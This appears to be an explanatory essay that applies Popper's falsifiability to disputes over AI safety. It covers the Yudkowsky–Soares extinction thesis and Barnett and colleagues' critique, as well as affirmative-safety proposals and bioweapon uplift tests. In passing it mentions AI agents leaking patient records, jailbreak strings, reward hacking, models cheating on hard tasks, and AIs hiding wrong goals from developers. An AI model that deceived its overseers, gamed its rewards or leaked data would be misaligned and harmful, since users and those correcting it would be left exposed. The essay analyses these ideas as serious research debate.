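# Testing claims that an AI system is safe and claims that it could fail

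## Popper's two kinds of statement and the two claims about AI

Disputes about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often come down to two claims about the same system. A *safety claim* is that the system will not fail in some specified harmful way, and a *possibility claim* is that it could. If both claims concern the same failure under the same conditions, exactly one is true. A single such failure proves the possibility claim and refutes the safety claim, but no number of tests without one can prove the safety claim or refute the possibility claim.

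The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) analysed this pattern in the 1930s. People on several sides of the AI debate now use his work to argue about whether those who warn of danger, those who claim safety, or both must make their claims testable.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to answer patients' emails. The developer claims that the agent will never send one patient's records to another. A critic claims that some message would get it to do so. Testers send ten thousand messages and see no leak, but a message they haven't tried could still cause one. Then a patient forwards a tangled email thread, and the agent replies with someone else's blood results. This one leak shows that the developer's claim is false and the critic's is true, despite the ten thousand tests without a leak.

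AI safety researchers have noticed the same thing in their own work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical safety argument for one AI design. It concedes that tests can refute the claim that a key term in the argument is small, but cannot certify that claim on their own. Certification needs an argument from the structure of the system.

### Strictly universal and strictly existential statements

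Popper published *Logik der Forschung* in 1935 and his English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, in 1959. Section 15 relies on a distinction between universal and individual names. Universal names, such as "planet" and "H2O", can be defined without mentioning any particular thing. "Napoleon" and "the Atlantic" are individual names. A strict statement contains only universal names, so it isn't limited to any place or time. "All ravens are black" is a *strictly universal statement* because it is about everything of a kind. "There are white ravens" is a *strictly existential statement*, meaning that something of a kind exists somewhere at some time.

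To deny a statement of either kind is always to assert one of the other. In symbols, ∀ stands for "for every", ∃ for "there is at least one", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then" and ≡ for "is equivalent to". With R for "is a raven", B for "is black" and W for "is white":

¬∀x (Rx → Bx) ≡ ∃x (Rx ∧ ¬Bx)

In words: "not all ravens are black" means the same as "there is a raven that is not black".

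¬∃x (Rx ∧ Wx) ≡ ∀x (Rx → ¬Wx)

In words: "there are no white ravens" means the same as "every raven is something other than white".

Popper uses this equivalence to rewrite the laws of nature as prohibitions. The law of the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". Anyone who accepts a report that such a machine is running somewhere must give up the law. The law is therefore *falsifiable*, which means that some possible observation could contradict it, not that it is false. No number of black ravens could contradict the statement "there are white ravens", since a white one may be somewhere else. That statement is, however, *verifiable*, because a possible observation, the sight of one white raven, could establish it. Nobody can search the whole world, past and future included, so the law cannot be verified and the statement about ravens cannot be falsified. Popper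 calls both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable".

The two claims about the hospital's agent fit these forms. Let U mean "is a possible use of the system" and let F mean "is a use in which the system fails in the specified way".

| Claim | In symbols | After one failure | After any number of tests without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | ∀x (Ux → ¬Fx) | Refuted | Not proved |
| Possibility claim | ∃x (Ux ∧ Fx) | Proved | Not refuted |

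"Safe" and "possible" each have several meanings, and the fit is exact only once both sides have settled on one.

One might object that a claim about one AI product is not strict in Popper's sense, because it contains an individual name. One of his footnotes suggests a reply by giving two meanings of "pasteurized": "treated as Louis Pasteur advised", which depends on a proper name, and "heated to 80 degrees for ten minutes", which does not. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers and the program that runs it, so one could likewise specify it by those numbers instead of its brand name.

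The size of the search matters more in practice. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, gives the example of a pearl ten times larger than the next largest pearl. The claim that such a pearl exists is irrefutable, because the pearl might be somewhere nobody has looked. The claim that it is in this box now is easy to refute by opening the box. A claim about one AI system also limits the search, but there is still an enormous amount to check. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10^94 different messages of twenty fragments each, and real conversations run far longer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats the possible inputs and outputs of capable systems as effectively unbounded, and concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system. Treating the two claims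 as strict therefore does little harm for such systems. It would be a mistake for a traffic-light controller with two hundred possible states, because an engineer can check them all.

### Where the asymmetry comes from

At the end of section 15, Popper denies that logic itself favours universal claims over existential ones, writing that "no asymmetry of any purely logical relationship is involved". Each universal statement has an existential counterpart, and whatever verifies one falsifies the other. The asymmetry appears only in their relation to singular statements, which are reports of single observed events. Such a report can contradict a universal statement or establish an existential one, but it can never do the reverse. This matters a great deal to scientists because they use such reports as their tests.

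Preferring falsifiable statements is a further step. Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark that separates empirical science from everything else. He classed strictly existential statements as non-empirical, which he describes as a decision and defends as helpful and consistent with ordinary usage. So a developer can fairly complain that the critic's claim is irrefutable, but the critic can answer that the safety claim is unprovable for the same reason.

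According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to overthrow a theory, because the observer may be biased or the measurement wrong. Investigators have to decide whether to accept the report. Popper compared them to a jury, whose verdict follows rules and evidence but may still be mistaken. The leaked blood results might turn out to be a clerk's error or a forged screenshot. Until people accept the report, it neither refutes the developer's claim about the agent nor proves the critic's.

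### Hafnium

Popper saw that calling existential statements non-empirical invites an obvious objection, because physicists make such statements. They can deduce from the periodic table that elements with certain atomic numbers exist, including some that no chemist has yet found. Popper answered this objection with the case of element 72.

Chemists could not test the bare statement that element 72 exists, because failing to find it in one mineral left all the others to check. By the early 1920s, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr could use his theory of the atom to predict what the element would be like. *Hafnium and Niels Bohr* explains that if element 72 belonged to the rare earths, a group of chemically similar metals, one of its electron shells would have to hold fifteen electrons, which Bohr's theory ruled out. The theory therefore predicted that element 72 was not a rare earth.

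This prediction was risky because experimenters in England and France believed they had already found element 72 and that it was a rare earth. If it had turned out to be one, that would have been strong evidence against Bohr's theory. Finn Aaserud reports in *Hafnium*, a short history, that Bohr was at first inclined to accept the experimenters' result. By the end of 1922, his colleagues George Hevesy and Dirk Coster had established at his institute that the element met the theory's criteria. They named it hafnium, after the Latin for Copenhagen.

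Popper's version of the story is slightly oversimplified. *Element 72—Hafnium* records that Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up the best-known early periodic table, had already classed the missing element as a relative of zirconium. This amounted to predicting that it was not a rare earth, though he had no firm basis for doing so. Popper may also be too generous in writing that Bohr deduced the element's properties from his theory. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri points out in *The Changing Views of a Philosopher of Chemistry* that Bohr produced his first table of electron arrangements, in 1913, by working backward from chemical behaviour and spectral data. Popper's logical point still holds, because Bohr's prediction could have failed however he arrived at it.

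Popper's verdict therefore applies only to *isolated* existential statements. He later added the word "isolated" to the text and explained in a footnote that an existential statement, taken together with others, can make the whole theory more testable. The warning "Some AI system will one day deceive its makers" is isolated, and no observation could count against it. But a researcher with a theory of how deception arises in training might derive from it that models trained by a certain method will deceive testers in a certain setting in at least one run in twenty. Other people can test this second warning, so Popper's argument against existential statements does not apply to it.

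### The spell that summons the Devil

Popper gives an example in an appendix to *Conjectures and Refutations*. The hypothesis is that there is a finite series of Latin couplets which, if someone pronounces them in the right manner at the right time and place, will at once make the Devil appear, as a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof. A successful performance would verify this, but no number of failures could falsify it, because there would always be other verses, pronunciations and places to try.

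Some of Popper's friends among the positivists, philosophers who judged whether a statement was scientific by whether it could be verified, told him that the hypothesis was empirical and false. Popper asked how they knew, since no observation could show it to be false. He argued that in an infinite or sufficiently large universe the hypothesis is almost certain to be true, roughly because almost anything consistent will happen somewhere, and that failed incantations can never lower its probability. People who count the hypothesis as empirical and base their beliefs on probability should therefore believe in the spell. Popper preferred to call it non-empirical, since he could then reject it "on grounds other than observational evidence".

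He illustrates those grounds with a similar claim, that some Latin formula cures all diseases. Nobody can try every formula, but everything we know about diseases counts against any of them working. He would ask of any irrefutable theory what problem it is supposed to solve, whether it solves that problem better than its rivals do, and whether it conflicts with other theories that we need. Our knowledge of diseases did come from observation, but it bears on the magic formula only indirectly, through theories that have passed tests of their own.

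Suppose someone claims that there is a string of words which, typed into a chatbot, will make it give out instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. This claim has the same logical form as Popper's example of the spell: a finite sequence of words, properly delivered, brings on the bad event. But the form of a possibility claim doesn't show whether it deserves belief. Background knowledge counts against the spell and supports the claim about chatbots, because people have found such strings for one chatbot after another.

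An unfalsifiable claim is not necessarily false or unworthy of attention. Popper observes that determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable but cannot both be true, so irrefutability does not show whether a theory is true or false. He also thinks that irrefutable theories are open to rational criticism as they stand. He imagines someone telling Immanuel Kant, who held that full knowledge of a person's present state would allow us to predict that person's actions, that he must spell out the description so that others can test it. Popper rejects this demand because it would prevent anyone from discussing an irrefutable theory until its author had replaced it with a testable one. That passage counts against quoting Popper as a reason to ignore untestable warnings about AI. Untestable ideas can also become testable later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* cites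 his example of Copernicus, whose sun-centred theory yielded no prediction that could have refuted it until later astronomers worked out how to test it.

People can make the same mistake about safety claims by treating an unprovable claim as a false one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that complete verification of AI agents is impossible, but explicitly denies that safe agents are therefore impossible to build.

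### Burden of proof and burden of testability

These disputes involve two duties. The *burden of proof* is the duty to give evidence, and it falls on the side that loses if nobody gives any. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, because the defendant is acquitted if neither side presents evidence. The *burden of testability* is the duty to say in advance what observation would count against one's claim. Popper stated it as a rule for anyone who wants real support for a theory: "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

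A person can meet either duty without meeting the other. Suppose the hospital's developer claims that the agent leaks records in fewer than one message in 100,000, and promises to withdraw the claim if an independent tester finds ten leaks in 100,000 messages. The claim is testable, but the developer has not yet offered any evidence for it. Suppose the critic then points to a real leak from last year's version of the agent as a sign that the new version could leak too. This is evidence, though perhaps not much, but she has not met the burden of testability if she will not name any result that would change her mind.

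Neither duty follows from the logic of section 15. Navaie holds that in AI safety the burden of proof is sharply asymmetric, and that safety claims are conjectures which must survive severe tests. The argument for the asymmetry is that many of the possible harms would be irreversible. That argument is about stakes, and a reader could accept it without accepting Popper's logic, or the reverse. The logic does settle how hard each duty is to meet. A precise safety claim is testable as it stands, but observation can never fully prove it. A single failure would prove a possibility claim, but its author has to add something, as Bohr did, before anyone can test it. Each side therefore has an interest in arguing about the burden it finds lighter, which is worth remembering when either appeals to Popper. The mathematician Olle Häggström is among those who have criticised how people use Popper in this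 debate.

### Evidence by degree

The discussion so far has treated an observation as either settling a claim or leaving it open. Many statisticians and philosophers instead hold that evidence raises or lowers a claim's credibility by degrees. Popper rejected this view. He held that the most we can say for a theory is that it has withstood severe tests, and that all universal theories, even the best, have a probability of zero.

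The basic tool of the rival standard is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For an observation E and hypotheses H₁ and H₂, it is

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

where P(E | H₁) is the probability of E if H₁ is true. Suppose that the hospital's agent either never leaks records (H₁) or leaks them in one message in a hundred, at random (H₂). Testers send a hundred messages and see no leak. If H₁ is true, that result was certain. If H₂ is true, its probability was 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.37. The ratio is 1/0.37, about 2.7. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "never leaks" a probability of about 73 per cent. One leak, on the other hand, has a probability of zero under H₁, which brings the ratio to zero and sinks the hypothesis. Popper's refutation survives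 on this standard as the extreme case.

The clean tests were evidence here only because H₂ specified a leak rate. If that rate had been one message in a million, a hundred clean messages would have been almost equally probable under either hypothesis, and the ratio would have been very close to 1. The bare claim that the agent *could* leak gives no rate, so it fixes no probability for the clean result. Neither side can use the hundred messages as evidence about that claim until someone specifies how often the leaks are supposed to happen.

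## The case that those who warn of danger must make their claims testable

If a critic says only that an AI system could fail, and not how often or in what setting, no test can prove the critic wrong. Several AI optimists think such a warning deserves little weight until its author names a result that would count against it.

### Andreessen's questions

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes this case bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He says that people who want to restrict AI, or ban its development, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe hold a non-scientific position, and he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone, and reports that the main reply to these questions is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

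That reply is true but nearly worthless. Nobody can prove by observation that the spell for summoning the Devil doesn't exist either, so anyone who accepts the reply as a reason to act would have to act on every danger anyone can describe. The security researcher Cormac Herley has made a similar complaint about computer-security advice. Some of Andreessen's opponents used the reply to call for drastic measures. He mentions proposals ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres.

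Andreessen asks critics for more than one thing. A critic could define a danger zone, such as the point at which an AI agent can copy itself to other computers without help, and still have no theory that a test could refute. Andreessen also argues that AI is only code, isn't alive and therefore has no goals. If he is right, the warning is false whether or not anyone can test it.

Computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and computational linguist Shalom Lappin discussed *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, in a 2017 article, *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real*. They wrote that much of the argument that it threatens human survival seems to "rest on mere logical possibility". They accept that such a threat is logically possible, but so are many other disasters. Before we decide how to respond to any of them, they say, we need an estimate of the risk and a good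 understanding of what would cause it. They think scientists know enough about climate change and gene editing to assess those threats, but not enough about superintelligence.

A warning about AI could meet this standard without a decisive experiment, by giving a well-supported account of how the harm would come about. Nobody can run the coming century twice to see what carbon dioxide does, but physicists know enough about how it traps heat to quantify the danger. Dubhashi and Lappin also judged the probability of superintelligence to be exceedingly small for the foreseeable future, but their reasons are weaker now. They pointed out that AI had succeeded mainly at narrow tasks, with large amounts of labelled training data. Chatbots have since learned from unlabelled text to work across a wide range of subjects. The demand for a mechanism doesn't depend on that forecast, however. Häggström,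 whose book was among those they criticized, answered that their own side should face the same standard.

### The argument of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

The most developed version of the demand for testable claims is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will get a system whose preferences are very different from ours, and that once it is more powerful than we are, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

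Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, note that this thesis concerns existing training methods. Those methods have already produced many AI systems that millions of people use and researchers can study. A theory about what the methods produce should therefore make predictions about these systems. If its only predictions are about a future superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

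They write that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. They ask instead for evidence for the theory behind the prediction. Physicists could take Bohr's prediction about element 72 seriously before anyone had isolated the metal, because his theory had already accounted for the spectrum of hydrogen.

Barnett and colleagues look for such evidence in the book and find almost none. In the chapter on why AIs will end up with the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, but they find effectively no research. An online supplement lists real cases of AI misbehaviour, but they think these cases look human rather than alien.

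They also think the existing evidence points the other way. People use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, often with new tools, yet "rarely, if ever" catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

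Barnett and colleagues argue that this answer would discredit any good behaviour by anyone. Suppose a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. One could even say that most of the possible goals that involve sharing cookies aren't generous. But without specific evidence that the coworker wants to kill people, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible. Barnett and colleagues find the hypothesis that current AIs hide murderous plans behind good behaviour implausible for the same reason.

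The cookie example is a good one, but it shows something slightly different from what the essay needs. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies are weak evidence for either. We dismiss the poisoning hypothesis because we know a lot about coworkers, and hardly any of them are murderers. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences. The example also leaves out the effect of training. If an employer had dismissed everyone who failed to bring cookies, bringing them would be much weaker evidence that the remaining employees were kind. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers have trained chatbots in a similar way. So the two sides disagree mainly about how likely hidden bad motives were to begin with, and the example can't settle that.

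Finally, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before today's chatbots, neither foresaw these systems nor predicted that AI with such skill in language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When evidence seemed to challenge their views, they said it had been compatible with them all along. Whether they reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything, Barnett and colleagues think the result is a theory that explains data only after the fact. They object to this method, which they call closer to theology than to science, and not to being wrong. The belief that the Earth is flat is wrong, but they wouldn't call it theological, because it stems from misread observations.

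### A different fault from the one Popper described

It is easy to hear "unfalsifiable" and think of Popper's white raven. But "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is not an existential statement. Let S mean "is a superintelligence that someone builds with anything like present methods" and D mean "kills everyone". The thesis is then

∀x (Sx → Dx)

The thesis that any superintelligence would kill us all is falsifiable by Popper's criterion, because a single superintelligence that left us alive would refute it. But we can test it only by building a superintelligence, which is what the thesis warns against, and if it is true, nobody will be left to record the result.

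So when Barnett and colleagues call the theory functionally unfalsifiable, they are complaining that it makes no predictions about the systems we have and that its defenders adjust it after the fact. Popper objected to such adjustment too, arguing that Marx had offered a testable theory of history and that Marx's followers rescued it from its failed predictions by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence. Adding a place and a time can make an isolated existential claim testable, but it will not help someone whose theory makes no predictions about present systems. That person has to work out what else the theory implies, publish the answer and then stick to it.

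The essay is not entirely consistent on this point. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "would most naturally predict" that we'd catch AIs plotting. If so, the theory makes a prediction about present systems, and the evidence counts against it, so they can't also say that it predicts nothing. They could reply that the theory in its natural sense has failed, and that its defenders have retreated to a sense in which it predicts nothing. This is a reasonable accusation, but to prove it they would have to show what Yudkowsky and Soares committed themselves to beforehand.

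*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* presents evidence that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. A bad forecasting record is a reason to trust a forecaster less, but it refutes a theory only if the failed forecasts followed from that theory. For instance, a mistaken guess about who will build advanced AI may have no bearing on what the AI will do.

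### Endpoints and the path to them

Barnett had made much the same argument in 2024, in an online comment on MIRI's communications strategy. He had the impression that several people at MIRI put the probability of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused development. His own estimate was below 20 per cent. He wrote that a model of the world that supports confidence as high as theirs should almost certainly yield "novel predictions about the state of the world prior to AI doom". He wanted MIRI to back up that high confidence, but did not dispute that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous.

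According to Barnett, Yudkowsky responds to this kind of complaint by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called that a cop-out, since forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they go.

Other people in the discussion gave examples where Yudkowsky's principle holds. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, and its chance of surviving the next minute is 1/2. But its chance of surviving an hour is 1/2 multiplied by itself sixty times, which is less than one in a quintillion. Similarly, chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when the intermediate stages are very hard to observe.

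Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use chess as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They point out that we can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, but can easily predict that it will beat us. They think the same holds for AIs that act in the real world. The smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

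Barnett accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but asked why this should be one of those times. Chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to settle down. He had seen no comparable reason to expect advanced AI to lead to one particular outcome however people develop it, let alone one in which everyone is dead. He thought the chess comparison left out everything that matters, including whether the AI is playing a game in which its gain is our loss, whether all the AIs are on one team and all the humans on the other, whether the AI wants to win, and whether winning would mean killing us or just ending up with more resources.

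The chess analogy also leaves a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It supports the claim that a powerful AI will reach its goal, but they also hold that an AI's eventual preferences are "practically impossible to predict". To conclude that such an AI would cause our extinction, they need the further premise that almost any goal it might have would be fatal to us. They assert this premise, but no chess match is evidence for it. And we are so sure that Stockfish will win its next game because it and weaker programs have already beaten so many people.

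A participant made the best argument in the exchange by comparing doom to an asteroid. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can generally say where observers will see it on the way. Someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 almost always has forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too. Knowing an endpoint usually lets us predict something about the path, though not whatever we like. This is true even of the radioactive atom. If its half-life is about a minute, it is nearly certain to decay within the hour, and a physicist can check that about half of a large sample decays in the first minute.

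Another participant offered Leonardo da Vinci as a counterexample. Leonardo guessed that people would fly because birds do, long before anyone had a working machine, and the bird-like wings of early designs turned out not to matter. The participant argued that human intelligence likewise shows that intelligence is possible, and that there is no reason to think we have reached its limit. Barnett agreed that such reasoning can show that superintelligence is possible and that caution makes sense. But it cannot justify an estimate of 80 per cent, just as Leonardo could not have worked out from birds how many people would die in plane crashes.

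In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky wrote that some propositions about the future seem forced to him, but that these should be relatively rare because the future is hard to predict. He should therefore explain why extinction is one of them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that it may be impossible to predict the actions of systems more intelligent than ourselves. If so, nobody can confidently predict that building them will lead to doom or to safety.

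### What Yudkowsky and Soares accept as a test

The supplement does include something like a test. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one whose strange drives happen to produce helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. Both would be helpful in a typical conversation, so they say "we need to look at the edge cases". They say the misbehaviour they list looks just like what their "alien drives" theory predicts. They therefore accept that present systems can provide evidence, and the charge that their theory has no implications for such systems is too strong.

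Their treatment of good behaviour follows from the same distinction. Some versions of Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, resist attempts to make them harmful. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* argues that this isn't strong evidence of real concern about harm, because an AI with some brittle substitute for that concern would resist as well. The reasoning is logical. If resistance is about equally probable on either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so observing resistance should hardly change anyone's mind.

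But if misbehaviour in the edge cases counts as evidence for their theory, its absence has to count against it. A participant in the 2024 discussion argued similarly that MIRI's researchers must have grown more confident by seeing something that their view made more likely, so they could also have seen something that lowered their confidence. Suppose the alien-drives theory gives a 60 per cent chance that a new model will cheat when its tasks become too hard, and a rival theory gives 20 per cent. The odds in favour of alien drives over the rival theory triple if the model cheats (0.6/0.2 = 3) and halve if it doesn't (0.4/0.8 = 0.5).

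These numbers are invented. Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply any in their account of the edge cases, and here the complaint of Barnett and colleagues has force. Many behaviours could count as "weird", so Yudkowsky and Soares need to specify in advance which behaviour in edge cases their theory rules out. In the supplement, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they say that a chatbot switches between personas, and that the critical question is what drives the machinery that picks the persona. They may be right, but the same answer would fit many other results equally well, so the experiment does little to test their theory.

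They also warn against assuming that lessons from today's chatbots will apply to superintelligence, because new algorithms might produce AIs very unlike current ones, or the AIs might rewrite themselves. This caution weakens good news about chatbots as evidence against their thesis, but it equally weakens the bad news they list as evidence for it.

In a passage of the book that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time when AI is too weak to kill us and the time when it could. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", they write, and have to work after it on the first try. On this view, the lack of a decisive test is part of the danger rather than a defect in their theory, and it is just as much a problem for developers who hope that their safety methods will work.

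Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp gap. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could switch off like a simple tool but which couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can see problems and fix them. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory will face plenty of tests before any catastrophe. S.K., a reader who replied to the essay, answers with the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a company improves its AI version by version and fails to notice that one version has acquired the wrong goals, because nobody can read its reasoning. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to test, but they also have to be able to see the results. An outside review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

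### Dangers that appear late, and arguments from premises

Readers of the essay raised a more basic objection to its use of present systems as evidence. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues argued that until systems are very capable, some dangerous behaviour will either not appear or be trivially easy to correct. S.K. adds that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. The absence of such attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model would not try if it could succeed.

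If the theory of doom and its rival both predict that weak AIs will behave well, the good behaviour of chatbots doesn't favour either theory. But Andreessen's question about the danger zone is still a good one. Defenders of the theory of doom should say roughly how capable a system must be before the dangerous behaviour appears. Otherwise they can raise the threshold every time a stronger system behaves well, and no system's good behaviour will ever count against the theory.

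The same commenter also objected that if someone argues that a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to respond that there is no empirical evidence. This is correct but incomplete. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will collapse under a heavier lorry doesn't have to wait for the collapse, and anyone who rejects the conclusion must find a false premise or a mistake in the reasoning. But the engineer's premises include the strength of the steel, which someone has measured. A logical argument for a risk likewise needs evidence for its premises.

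Barnett and colleagues go on to attack a premise, the comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between training an AI and evolution. In their example, evolution "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes and ended up with people who use birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection works only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas *gradient descent*, the standard training method, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is much more like human learning, which is often predictable. For example, people raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will reliably condemn it too.

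A commenter objected that developers don't control the network so finely. They set all those numbers only through a simple score to optimise and a fixed update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA, so the commenter thinks the evolutionary comparison still holds.

Both sides can make progress on this without a superintelligence. Researchers can train models under one set of conditions, ask people with each view to predict how the models will behave under another, and see whose predictions are more accurate. The results might not carry over to far more capable systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, but they would at least be evidence about the premise of that argument.

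### What a confident warning owes

The essay's conclusion is still stronger than its argument supports. Without supporting evidence, a theory remains as credible as it was at the start. Barnett and colleagues can therefore move from "there is no specific evidence" to "implausible" only if the theory's starting credence was low. In 2024 Barnett argued that it was, because past technology has a good record. People who think that superintelligence would be unlike past technology will not accept that argument, and the absence of predictions doesn't require them to.

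The demand for testable claims is much more persuasive when a warning is made with high confidence. "This could go badly" needs little support, but "This will almost certainly kill everyone" rules out nearly every other future, and someone who knows enough to do that should know something about the next few years. A defender of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential 2014 book on the same danger, rejected the charge of unfalsifiability in a discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*. But even this defender conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

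Such predictions have to be ones that the other side would not make. One participant in the 2024 discussion expected a fairly safe AI, able to do many office jobs, to arrive before any deadly one, and doubted that being right about this would persuade anybody. It shouldn't, because plenty of optimists expected the same. Another predicted that there would still be no clear theory of how to give AIs the right goals, but many people who expect AI to turn out well could agree with that.

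A warning also earns little credit if it repeats what researchers have already observed. A commenter on an essay by the three founders of the start-up Mechanize disputed that MIRI deserves praise for foreseeing how AIs would exploit flaws in their training. Researchers had already seen this in 1998, when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on each lap.

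Pessimists can make testable claims without waiting for a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, asked whether Barnett would make the same complaints about him. Barnett replied that they disagreed in many ways, but that Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years, and that he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable".

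## The case that those who claim safety must demonstrate it

An AI company has the model, the records of its training and the staff to test it, while outside critics have to base their predictions largely on what the company publishes. By releasing the model, the company also implies that it is safe enough to release. Many people who worry about AI think the company should therefore have to show that the model is safe enough before anyone else has to show a danger.

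Popper's logic partly supports this view. A precise safety claim is testable as it stands, so it is fair to ask the hospital's developer to test the claim that its agent never leaks records. But that doesn't show that the developer should lose the argument if the tests are inconclusive.

One argument for requiring developers to demonstrate safety is that they have more control over the evidence. They choose which tests to run and which results to publish, while a critic can't inspect the system's training or send it a million messages. Another is that failures can harm people who had no say in whether the system was used, such as patients whose data an agent leaks. Requiring critics to prove the danger would also give developers a reason not to look for it.

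### Affirmative safety

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, urged governments to require companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power to present "affirmative evidence of safety" before going ahead. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a proactive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. Regulators would name the risks and set the thresholds. The paper's illustrative thresholds are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power, but it doesn't say what period these figures cover.

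This is a more modest demand than "prove that it's safe", because a developer would have to show only that failure is sufficiently improbable, not that it will never happen. The model is nuclear power, where reactor designers in the United States have to show that they expect serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can watch a reactor for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from what they know about how the parts fail.

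Miotti and Wasil argue against *responsible scaling policies*, voluntary rules under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and chooses protections based on the results. They object that the company presumes its AI is safe until an auditor shows otherwise. The auditor would need a complete list of dangerous abilities and the situations in which they matter, and no such list exists. They add that if the danger is extinction, waiting for proof of it defeats the purpose.

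In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) starts from the opposite default, asking what would convince the head of an AI company that a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. In 2024 the best models did as well on hard biology questions as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything online. But they did far worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. Even a model that could do this might be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Righetti concludes that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes isn't clearly dangerous.

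Righetti therefore suggests working backward from a trial that would change minds. Researchers would give non-experts $50,000 each, access to a laboratory set up like a garage and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. If far more of the AI group succeeded, he thinks experts and officials could agree to impose very costly protections. One reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. Another answered that this would be alarming, but that safeguards on AI models would probably do little about it.

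*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply evidence of safety. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that a new model has passed every easy test and nobody has yet run the big trial. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous or that it is safe, so the company can release it on Righetti's assumption but not under Miotti and Wasil's rule. Righetti himself warns that models may soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too flimsy to act on. His trial would at least give people who warn of biological weapons a way to meet the burden of testability.

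### Yampolskiy's larger burden

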